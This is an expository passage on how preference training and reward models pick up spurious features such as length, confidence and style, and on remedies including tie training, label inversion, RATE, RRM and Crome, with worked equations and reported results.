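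Tien and colleagues found several conditions that made such errors worse. One was distractor features, such as joint angles, which the reward model received as input but the true reward didn't use. The more of them the researchers removed, the better the reaching robot did. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the problem was a causal feature in the wrong form. Noisy labels also did great damage, and with some kinds of noise the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. When the feeding reward model's input left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

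### A model with two features

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use a model simple enough to work through by hand to explain how preference training of language models can go wrong in the same way. They describe each answer by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, some for causal features and some for spurious ones. The policy is log-linear, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, so training can change the weights $\theta$ but not the features.

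Write $\Delta$ for the winner's features minus the loser's, and $v=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the change in the weights during training, times $\beta$. The DPO loss on one pair is then $-\log\sigma(v^\top\Delta)$. A linear reward model with weights $v$ has the same loss, so the argument covers the first half of RLHF too. For small $z$, $-\log\sigma(z)\approx\log2-z/2+z^2/8$, which gives an average loss of

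$$\mathcal{L}(v)\approx\log 2-\tfrac12\,v^\top\mu+\tfrac18\,v^\top\Sigma v,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average lead of winners over losers on each feature, and $\Sigma$ holds the second moments, which record how much the features differ within pairs and how far those differences go together. Setting the gradient to zero gives the weights at the end of training:

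$$v=2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

This formula requires the score differences $v^\top\Delta$ to stay small, which Moya and colleagues call the local regime. It also requires that no feature be an exact combination of the others, since $\Sigma$ would then have no inverse. Moya and colleagues also assume invariance, meaning that changing an answer's spurious features while holding its causal ones fixed would not change people's preferences.

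Take one causal feature, correctness, and one spurious feature, a confident tone. Let both have a second moment of 1 and a cross-moment of 0.6, so that the more correct answer also tends to be the more confident one. Let winners lead by 0.5 on correctness and by 0.4 on confidence. Then

$$v=2\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.81\\0.31\end{pmatrix}$$

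The trained model gives confidence more than a third of the weight it gives correctness. (A typical score difference here is about 1, which is near the limit of the approximation.)

Moya and colleagues trace the spurious weight to two sources, the winners' average lead on the spurious feature and its correlation with causal ones. With second moments of 1 and a cross-moment $\rho$, the weight on confidence is

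$$v_s=\frac{2(\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the winners' leads on correctness and confidence. Without any correlation, the lead of 0.4 alone would produce a weight of 0.8. Without any lead, the correlation alone would produce a weight of $-0.94$, and the model would mark confident answers down. Moya and colleagues call this second effect leakage of weight from causal features into spurious ones, but in this example it has the opposite sign from what the word suggests.

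### When the two sources cancel

If winners led by only 0.3 on confidence, the two effects would cancel, leaving a weight of zero on confidence and 1 on correctness. In general, they cancel when $\mu_s=\rho\,\mu_c$, meaning that winners are more confident by exactly the amount their lead in correctness predicts.

This agrees with the theorem in the paper, which states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either source is present. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so means and correlations drawn at random would practically never meet the condition. Real labels are not drawn at random, however, and one important kind does meet it. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond to correctness alone. Put the two answers of each pair in random order and let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the first answer's leads on correctness and confidence. The first answer wins with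 probability $\sigma(a\,d_c)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14a\,d_c$, where $a$ measures how strongly raters respond to correctness. The winners' average leads are then

$$\mu_c\approx\tfrac{a}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_c^2],\qquad \mu_s\approx\tfrac{a}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_c\,d_s]$$

and their ratio is exactly the $\rho$ that cancellation requires. With unlimited data the result also holds without the approximation, because a model of the correct form recovers the true weights, including the zero.

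A spurious weight that persists with unlimited data is therefore a sign that the labels depart from Bradley–Terry on the features available to the model. The obvious cause is that raters are swayed by confidence, although that breaks the invariance assumption. Another is that confidence acts as a proxy for something raters care about but the features omit, as when Tien and colleagues left the food out of the features.

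A Bradley–Terry model can give weight to confidence even when raters ignore it. Suppose the better answer leads on correctness by one point in half the pairs and by three points in the rest, and is always one point more confident. Raters pick the better answer 60% of the time, however large the gap in correctness. Bradley–Terry assumes that a larger gap makes the choice more reliable, so correctness fits these labels badly. The constant lead in confidence fits the constant 60% perfectly, so the model gives correctness a weight of 0 and confidence a weight of 0.4.

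Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, that DPO and RLHF pick up spurious features even from correctly labelled data and in the limit of infinite data. The last example suggests that this can happen, but it isn't inevitable when the labels are correct.

Whether more data will help depends on this distinction. More data would have helped in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following, which only lacked informative pairs. In the example with weights of 0.81 and 0.31, a larger dataset from the same source would only make the estimate of 0.31 more precise. Moya and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall in use into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which doesn't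 shrink as pairs are added.

The shift term does harm only if the spurious feature behaves differently after training. As long as better answers are still more confident, the weight on confidence is harmless and may help. If the pattern reverses, so that better answers are 0.4 lower on confidence instead of 0.4 higher, their average lead in score falls from 0.53 to 0.28, and many close pairs will be ranked in the wrong order.

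### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is tie training, which leaves the loss unchanged and adds a new kind of pair to the data:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in other ways.
2. Label each pair at random, or include it twice with opposite labels.
3. Mix these ties with the ordinary pairs and train as usual.

Training on randomly labelled ties penalises any difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose the model scores the more confident answer in a tie one point higher. If the label favours that answer, the loss is already fairly low, and the push towards confidence has a strength of $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$. If the label favours the other answer, the push against confidence has a strength of 0.73. Over many balanced labels, the second push outweighs the first, and the weight on confidence shrinks until the model scores both answers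 equally and the pushes balance. The weight on correctness gets no direct push because the two answers are equally correct.

In the two-feature example, let ties make up 25% of the data and differ only in confidence, with a second moment of 1. The ordinary pairs keep three quarters of their influence. The ties add nothing to the averages, because their labels balance, and add 0.25 to the second moment of confidence:

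$$v=2\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.45\\0.45&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.375\\0.3\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.88\\0.21\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on confidence falls by a third, and the model relies more on correctness. If the correlation with confidence later reverses, the better answers now lead by 0.36 on average instead of 0.28. If half the data were ties, the weights would be 0.93 on correctness and 0.12 on confidence. Training only on ties would remove the spurious weight entirely, but the model would then learn nothing about correctness, so the data must include some ordinary pairs.

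With several spurious features, ties that differ in many ways at once are safer than ties that differ in only one. If length and formatting again have second moments of 1 and a cross-moment of 0.6, and winners lead by 0.4 on length and 0.3 on formatting, ordinary training gives length a weight of 0.69 and formatting a weight of 0.19. When 25% of the data are ties that differ only in length, the weight on length falls to 0.45, but the weight on formatting rises to 0.33. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar substitution when they penalised length. Moya and colleagues' guarantee permits this outcome because it concerns the combined influence of all spurious features. The guarantee also needs a technical condition that excludes badly designed ties.

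Moya and colleagues tested the method beyond the log-linear case. They first used a small neural network whose inputs were a random nonlinear mixture of causal and spurious features, so no single input was purely causal or purely spurious. On test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, ordinary training stayed at about 25% accuracy, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. This gain appeared only once the training set reached around 32,000 pairs, probably because estimation error hid it in smaller sets.

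The other test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details did not, but in training they went along with quality almost perfectly. The researchers tried two kinds of tie, one with a large contrast in these irrelevant details and one with little contrast:

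| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The larger number of training pairs probably doesn't explain the tie-trained models' advantage. The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but their results differed by ten points in the hardest test, and extra ordinary pairs had not improved results in the neural-network experiment. The 83% in the middle column suggests that some reliance on irrelevant details remains. When those details vary at random, even a small weight on them can change a close decision.

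### Choosing the ties

Since some ties do more good than others, a developer with a large pool may want only the best of them. *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, gives two rules for choosing. Both start from a model trained on ordinary pairs alone and ask how much each tie would reduce its reliance on spurious features. The measure of reliance, $E$, is the average square of the part of the score difference that comes from spurious features. In the log-linear model, adding tie $j$ with a small weight lowers $E$ by an amount proportional to

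$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\big\langle\nabla_s E,\;K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle$$

The first factor depends on the margin $m_j$, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If the model already scores them equally, the margin is zero and the tie has no effect. The second factor compares $\nabla_sE$, the direction in which reliance grows fastest, with $d_j$, the difference in spurious features between the tied answers, after adjusting for the curvature $K_s$ of the loss. When the two factors have opposite signs, the tie increases reliance on spurious features.

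The influence rule ranks ties by this whole expression, which is the best choice as long as the added ties have little total weight. It needs gradients and an estimate of the curvature, which take a lot of computation for a language model. The margin rule ranks ties by the size of $m_j$ alone, which takes only one scoring pass. If the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary pairs, the margin rule is the best rule that uses only margins, because a tie with a large margin also tends to point in a useful direction.

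The approximations held up well in log-linear simulations, where the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would help or hurt in 99.8% of cases. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. A second task added emojis to real safety data, in which the safe answer always wins, so that safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Choosing ties by margin gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, compared with 59.3% for choosing at random. The advantage narrows as the selection approaches the whole pool, because both methods then choose mostly the same ties.

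The ties in these experiments were sound because of how the researchers made them, for instance by deleting emojis from an answer. The margin rule could fail on natural data, where some supposed ties may be pairs of unequal quality. A good model would score the answers in those pairs far apart, so the rule would select them, and training on them would make the model less sensitive to quality.

### Inverting the labels

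Some datasets contain unintended ties. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found them while teaching language models new facts. They first trained a model on texts containing the facts, then built preference pairs in which the winner was a reference answer and the loser was the model's own answer to the same question. This is a common way to suppress errors, but the model had already learned many of the facts. About two thirds of the losing answers were factually correct on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and 85% were correct on AToKE, which covers facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. Most pairs therefore differed only in style, and ordinary DPO trained the model to avoid correct answers.

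Their method has another language model judge whether each losing answer is factually right. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the label is inverted, so that the model's own answer becomes the winner. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the losing answer is wrong. Each inverted pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=1/3$, each inverted pair counts half as much as an ordinary one, but there are twice as many of them, so the two groups have equal total weight. If the style difference is the same in both groups, their effects on style cancel at the start of training, and only the effect of the difference in facts remains.

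| | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Style-Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, best checkpoint | 56.2% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| AToKE | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY gain is modest. The best checkpoints from three training runs averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and the lowest was barely above the starting model. The AToKE gain is large, but for this model it comes from one run. Two other base models showed the same ordering. Ordinary DPO did the least harm to the model whose losing answers were mostly wrong, as the explanation predicts.

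Tie training with balanced labels leaves the winners' average lead on style unchanged and penalises any use of it, whereas inverted labels cancel the lead. In the two-feature example, suppose the inverted and ordinary pairs have the same average lead in confidence and the same total weight. The combined lead on confidence is then zero, but confidence is still correlated with correctness, and the formula gives it a weight of $-0.37$. Randomly labelled ties with the same total weight would give it a weight of 0.12. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their cancellation doesn't remove the effect of correlation, and they rely on short training to keep the model near its starting point.

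Something like this overshoot occurred. The losing answers were usually much longer than the reference answers, and inversion pushed the model's answers towards that length and past it. On QuALITY, its average answer grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end of training, when 14% of answers repeated themselves up to the length limit. An early version could hardly stop writing, because inverting so many pairs had taught it to avoid the marker that ends an answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara have not tried random labels on the same pairs, which would be the most useful way to compare the two methods.

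### Is this only rebalancing, and who finds the ties?

A reader of the post by Thornley and colleagues objected that adding ties simply weakens the spurious correlation in the data, which seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reply was that adding ties does change the data, but in an especially easy way. That seems right, because the result about unlimited data applies only to more data of the same kind, and ties are a different kind of data.

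Rebalancing by hand means finding pairs in which the better answer is the less confident one, and a developer can do that only for features they can name and measure. Balanced labels also work on differences that nobody has noticed, provided that the tied answers differ in them. They also don't push the model's weight on a feature past zero, whereas too many deliberately opposed pairs can make the model favor answers without the feature, as inversion did in the example above.

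Thornley and colleagues also consider the alternative of inspecting each near-tie, deciding which answer is slightly better and training on that. They argue that this takes more work for little gain, since a tiny difference in quality teaches the model little about quality. It is also riskier, because a judge with any bias towards confident answers will show it most when the answers are otherwise nearly equal. The preferred answers would then tend to be the more confident ones, and the training could backfire.

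Tie training also depends on a judge, because somebody has to decide that two answers are equally good. Suppose the judge treats one point of confidence as worth 0.2 points of correctness. They will call two answers equal when one is one point more confident but 0.2 points less correct. Balanced labels on such pairs push the model's weight on confidence towards 0.2 times its weight on correctness, not towards zero. Ordinary training produced a ratio of 0.38 in the two-feature example, so even this judge's ties would help, but ties from a judge with a ratio above 0.38 would increase the model's reliance on confidence. The tie-training paper responds similarly that ties chosen by careful judges can't make a model better than those judges, but can reduce its reliance on features that mislead hasty judges.

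Thornley and colleagues suggest collecting ties by letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good. They believe some companies already do this and then throw the tied pairs away. Another option is to have a model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and to check the result with a judge. Neither method has been tested on natural preference data. The language-model experiments with randomly labelled ties used a model of about a billion parameters and spurious features that the researchers had planted, so it is still unknown whether ties reduce wordiness or flattery in a large assistant.

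## Rewriting answers to isolate one attribute

In the hotel task, researchers could change the size of a lobby and leave the price alone because they controlled every detail of the descriptions. It is harder to change one attribute of an ordinary answer without changing others. The true counterfactual version of an answer, with a different length, doesn't exist, and it's often unclear what it would contain, since the extra words in a longer answer have to be about something.

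Researchers usually substitute a language model's rewrite, like the padded answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. Some use such rewrites to measure what an existing reward model responds to, and others train new reward models on them.

### Measuring with two rewrites

The measurement method with the most careful treatment of bad rewrites comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*. Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect

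$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ the same answer with and without the attribute. A naive comparison subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones, and so includes the effect of everything else that differs between them.

Comparing each answer with a rewritten version is better but still biased, because language models fix things that nobody asked them to fix. GPT-4o, for example, corrects nearly every typo it meets, whatever the instruction. The difference in score then includes the value of good spelling. RATE's solution is to have the model rewrite the text a second time, to put the attribute back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. Leaving out the prompt, each answer contributes

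$$\delta=\begin{cases}R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute}\\[4pt] R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

and the estimate is the average of $\delta$. The original text drops out, so both texts in each comparison have had their typos corrected.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should not matter at all, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. With typos in 30% of the words, two of the reviews received these scores:

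| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

From these two reviews, the naive estimate of the vowel's effect is $-7.6-(-5.2)=-2.4$. Comparing originals with single rewrites gives $-2.0$ for one review and 0 for the other, an average of $-1.0$. RATE gives 0 and $-0.1$, an average of $-0.05$. In the full dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

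Two assumptions guarantee that the unwanted edits cancel. Divide an answer into the attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling). First, the accidental changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. Second, the reward must be a sum, $R_{W,Z}+R_\xi$, so that spelling is worth the same in long and short answers. The expected difference is then

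$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=R_{W,Z}(1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(0,Z)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]-\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]}_{0}$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and don't claim that real rewriters meet them. If the second one fails, RATE measures the attribute's effect among texts in the rewriter's own polished style. That may be no great loss for a reward model whose job is to score answers from a language model.

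### What RATE found

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. They conclude that reported length bias may come mainly from naive evaluation. One reward model, designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, had improved less on length than a naive comparison suggested, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

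The sample rewrites help explain the result on length. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The original answers score about 0.12. In these eight, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when an original is compared with its rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when both versions are rewrites. One original, about the history of shooting games, had no capital letters. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from the clean-up rather than the added length.

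Length could still be a problem in training. A policy can raise its score through anything that accompanies length, and Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a policy trained on it. The average effect can also be near zero when a reward model rewards padding on some prompts and penalises it on others.

In the same samples, rewriting errors do not always cancel. When GPT-4o was asked to make an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, it changed what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do, which introduced a factual error. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. Because the error appeared only in the negative version, RATE attributes any drop in score it caused to sentiment. Some attributes also don't make sense for a given text. Two rewrites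 turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and used only datasets where the attribute was well defined.

Later work has tried to improve the rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares its own evidence-guided rewriting with a direct instruction, using AI judges that score each rewrite from 1 to 10. According to one judge, direct instructions scored 9.4 for adding an attribute but 8.0 for removing one, while the guided method scored 9.6 and 9.3. The gap under direct instructions suggests that errors can depend on the direction of the edit, which would be a problem for RATE's first assumption.

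### Borrowing answers from other questions

A reward model needs many training pairs, and one way to get them doesn't require rewriting answers. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried a simple version, pairing an answer with a random answer to a different prompt and labelling the relevant one as the winner. They report that this reduced the correlation between score and length in preliminary experiments, although it didn't target length.

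Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for robust reward model, developed the idea into a full method. They assume that a label depends on a contextual signal, meaning how well each answer fits the prompt, and on artefacts such as length or bold type, which are the same whatever the prompt. For each prompt they borrow the winning and losing answers from two other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs:

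- Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer wins.
- Six pairs contain two borrowed answers and count as ties.

Borrowed answers come from the same pool as the prompt's own, so an artefact such as bold type should be equally common among winners and losers in the new pairs. It then stops being a useful clue to which answer wins those pairs, even if nobody has thought to measure it. The original pairs stay in the dataset with their imbalance, however, so the new pairs dilute the artefact's advantage without removing it. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they claim to prove that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal arrow from artefacts to the label.

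Most of the new pairs are also too easy, such as those that only require telling a poem from a recipe. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded 700,000 original pairs to 2.4 million training examples. On RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard chat questions and by 5 on safety, but fell by 4 on reasoning.

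Each reward model then labeled data for DPO. The policy trained with RRM wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4 was 43.3%, compared with 41.1% for the other policy. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 52.5% and 33.5%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's mixed pairs effective.

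### Crome, step by step

Pairs of unrelated answers teach a reward model about relevance, but not about the difference between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a paper from Google DeepMind, add rewrites for that purpose. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback:

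1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its winning and losing answers and names five attributes that determine quality. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It also lists what would raise or lower each one.
2. Gemini rewrites the losing answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the winning answer to worsen one at a time. In one degraded version, greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter". Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the winner.
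3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute a good deal and left the others alone.
4. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
5. A filter keeps only those new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability misses the label by more than 0.2. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.
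6. The reward model trains on everything together.

With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores in a pair, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{winner, loser}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first sum is the usual preference loss, over original and rewritten pairs. The second has the same effect as the balanced labels in tie training. The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

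The ties in step 4 are meant to keep the reward model from learning side effects of the rewriting. If Gemini makes an answer clearer but also longer, training on the preference pair rewards both changes. The same two answers then appear under an unrelated question, labeled as a tie, which should teach the reward model not to reward length alone.

### Results and what might explain them

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, in two forms. One uses Bradley–Terry scores, and the other reads both answers and names the better one. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, all trained on UltraFeedback. Besides RewardBench, they used reWordBench, which alters the same test pairs in ways that mostly preserve their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding stray punctuation. Its creators hadn't released it, so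 Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. For the 9-billion-parameter model that reads both answers, accuracy was:

| | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. In the table, which averages three training runs, the corresponding gains over RRM are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 points. Crome's average beat RRM's in all six combinations of base model and form, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. The gains come almost entirely from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations and on hard chat in three.

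Crome's 8.0-point lead over RRM on reWordBench partly reflects higher accuracy in general, since it already leads by 5.3 points on the unaltered pairs. The alterations lowered accuracy by 21 points for the ordinary model, 18 for RRM and 15 for Crome, so Crome is more robust, but by less than the final column suggests. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below both baselines, as one would expect if the baselines benefit from patterns that hold only in that dataset.

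Crome's advantage over RRM may simply come from learning from Gemini. RRM rearranges existing answers, while Crome adds a large amount of new text in which a stronger model has marked the difference between good and bad. Any set of Gemini's corrections might help with reasoning and safety, whether or not each one isolates an attribute. Srivastava and colleagues address this by repeating the experiment with a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome still beat RRM, which they take as a sign that its strength comes from the causal method. But its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the rewriter's ability evidently matters a great deal. The paper doesn't compare Crome with a reward model trained on as many Gemini-written pairs with no attempt to change one attribute at a time.

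In a test closer to actual use, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT write $N$ answers to each prompt and let each reward model pick the best. GPT-4 judged the picks. With $N=4$, it preferred Crome's pick on 28% of prompts and RRM's on 14%, with the rest tied. With $N=32$, the shares were 45% and 22%. Crome also picked correct solutions to school mathematics problems more often.

The safety results from this procedure are less comfortable. On harmful prompts, the share of chosen answers that complied rose with $N$ for every reward model:

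| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome slows the increase, but selecting more strongly by its scores still makes the outcome less safe. Picking the best of 32 answers is also a weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning, which Srivastava and colleagues didn't try. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs of preference learning and found too little reported in any of them to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. They recommend that anyone testing such a repair use at least two starting policies and report how length, confidence and sycophancy change.

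### Matching answers by length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, target length specifically, whereas Crome leaves the spurious features unnamed. They treat an answer as determined by its content and its length, and sort lengths into five bins. To diagnose bias, they change an answer's length while preserving its content and check whether the reward model's preference flips. To correct it, they retrain the reward model on pairs that fall in the same length bin but differ in content, for example after a rewrite that removes details or replaces facts. They report less length bias in the scores and more concise answers from the resulting policy.

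Their method assumes that when two answers have about the same length, any preference between them reflects content. That ignores tone and formatting, which can differ at equal length. It also matters that a pair of equally long answers can't penalise a preference for length. It can only strengthen the competing signal. The two-feature model from the discussion of ties shows the difference, with length in place of confidence. Ordinary training gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.31, and making a quarter of the data ties reduced it to 0.21. If that quarter instead consists of equally long pairs in which winners lead on correctness by the usual 0.5, the weight is

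$$v=2\begin{pmatrix}1&0.45\\0.45&0.75\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.88\\0.27\end{pmatrix}$$

The improvement is small. If more reliable labels give winners in the new pairs a lead of 0.8, the weight falls to 0.15, lower than with ties. Matched pairs therefore help most when the rewriter makes one answer clearly worse, and help little when the two answers are so close that a judge labels them unreliably.

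### Does indifference carry over to relevant questions?

RRM and Crome both teach a reward model to ignore style when neither answer fits the question. Whether it then ignores style when both answers do fit depends on how it combines the two. Let $g$ measure relevance from 0 to 1, $u$ quality and $\ell$ length. Two reward models might compute

$$s_1=g\,u+c\,\ell\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_2=g\,(u+c\,\ell)$$

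Under an unrelated question, $g$ is about zero. In the first model, only length then remains in the score, so the ties force $c$ to zero. In the second model, both scores are zero whatever $c$ is, so the ties don't constrain $c$, and the preference for length remains on every relevant question. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing the second model when they explain that a reward model trained on their ties learns to reward bullet points only in answers that fit the question.

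The experiments suggest that indifference carries over only partially. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing the ties from RRM hardly mattered. The DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and its score on another benchmark rose slightly. But in Crome, adding any kind of tie to the upgraded and degraded answers improved results. One kind of tie keeps the original question and rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. These ties did best on reWordBench, where the questions are relevant and the changes mostly superficial, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. That is roughly what one would expect from partial transfer. A more direct test would use RATE to measure the effect of length on relevant questions before and after adding each kind of tie.

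These ties could also teach the model to ignore qualities that matter whatever the question is. If one of two irrelevant answers contains instructions for making a weapon, most people would not call the pair a tie, but both methods do. The evidence of harm is mixed. RRM lowered safety accuracy from 77.5% to 74.7% in the table above, but raised it in Liu and colleagues' own experiment and in the Bradley–Terry version of the same Gemma model.

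### Attributes that are tangled, missing or misjudged

In a simplified model where every attribute is either present or absent, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in Crome's learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. In their diagrams, however, the edits also change spurious attributes, which is why Crome needs the pairs labeled as ties.

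The paper's global warming example shows that changing one causal attribute can also change another. To make the winning answer less clear, Gemini deleted an example about cleared forests and the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat. These deletions also made the answer less complete, but the model that checks rewrites accepted it.

The same example complicates the claim that Crome needs no knowledge of spurious features and never alters them directly. Gemini listed conciseness and format as causes of quality, then padded the winning answer with filler to make a worse version. This pair directly teaches the reward model to prefer the shorter answer. That may well be the right preference here, since the user asked for a table and gained nothing from the padding. But Gemini's lists determine, question by question, whether length and formatting count as quality. If those lists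 give tidy formatting more weight than users do, the rewrites will teach the reward model to treat it as a cause of quality anyway.

An attribute that Gemini fails to name gets no rewrites. The reward model can still learn about it from the original preference pairs, but the ties may counteract that learning if the attribute matters in the same way for every question. Asking for exactly five attributes makes omissions likely when quality depends on many attributes, as in advice to someone who is grieving. It also doesn't allow for questions where only two or three attributes matter.

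Crome has one safeguard against the rewriter's own style. Because Gemini improves losing answers and worsens winning ones, its text appears among both the winners and the losers. If it had only written degraded answers, the reward model could have learned to give lower scores to anything that sounded like Gemini. However, filtering may upset this balance by removing more pairs of one kind than of the other. Srivastava and colleagues also describe an idea closer to RATE, in which the rewriter restores a degraded version of an answer and the reward model is trained on the original and the restored version as a tie. If the restoration is accurate, this would directly train the reward model to ignore the traces of rewriting.

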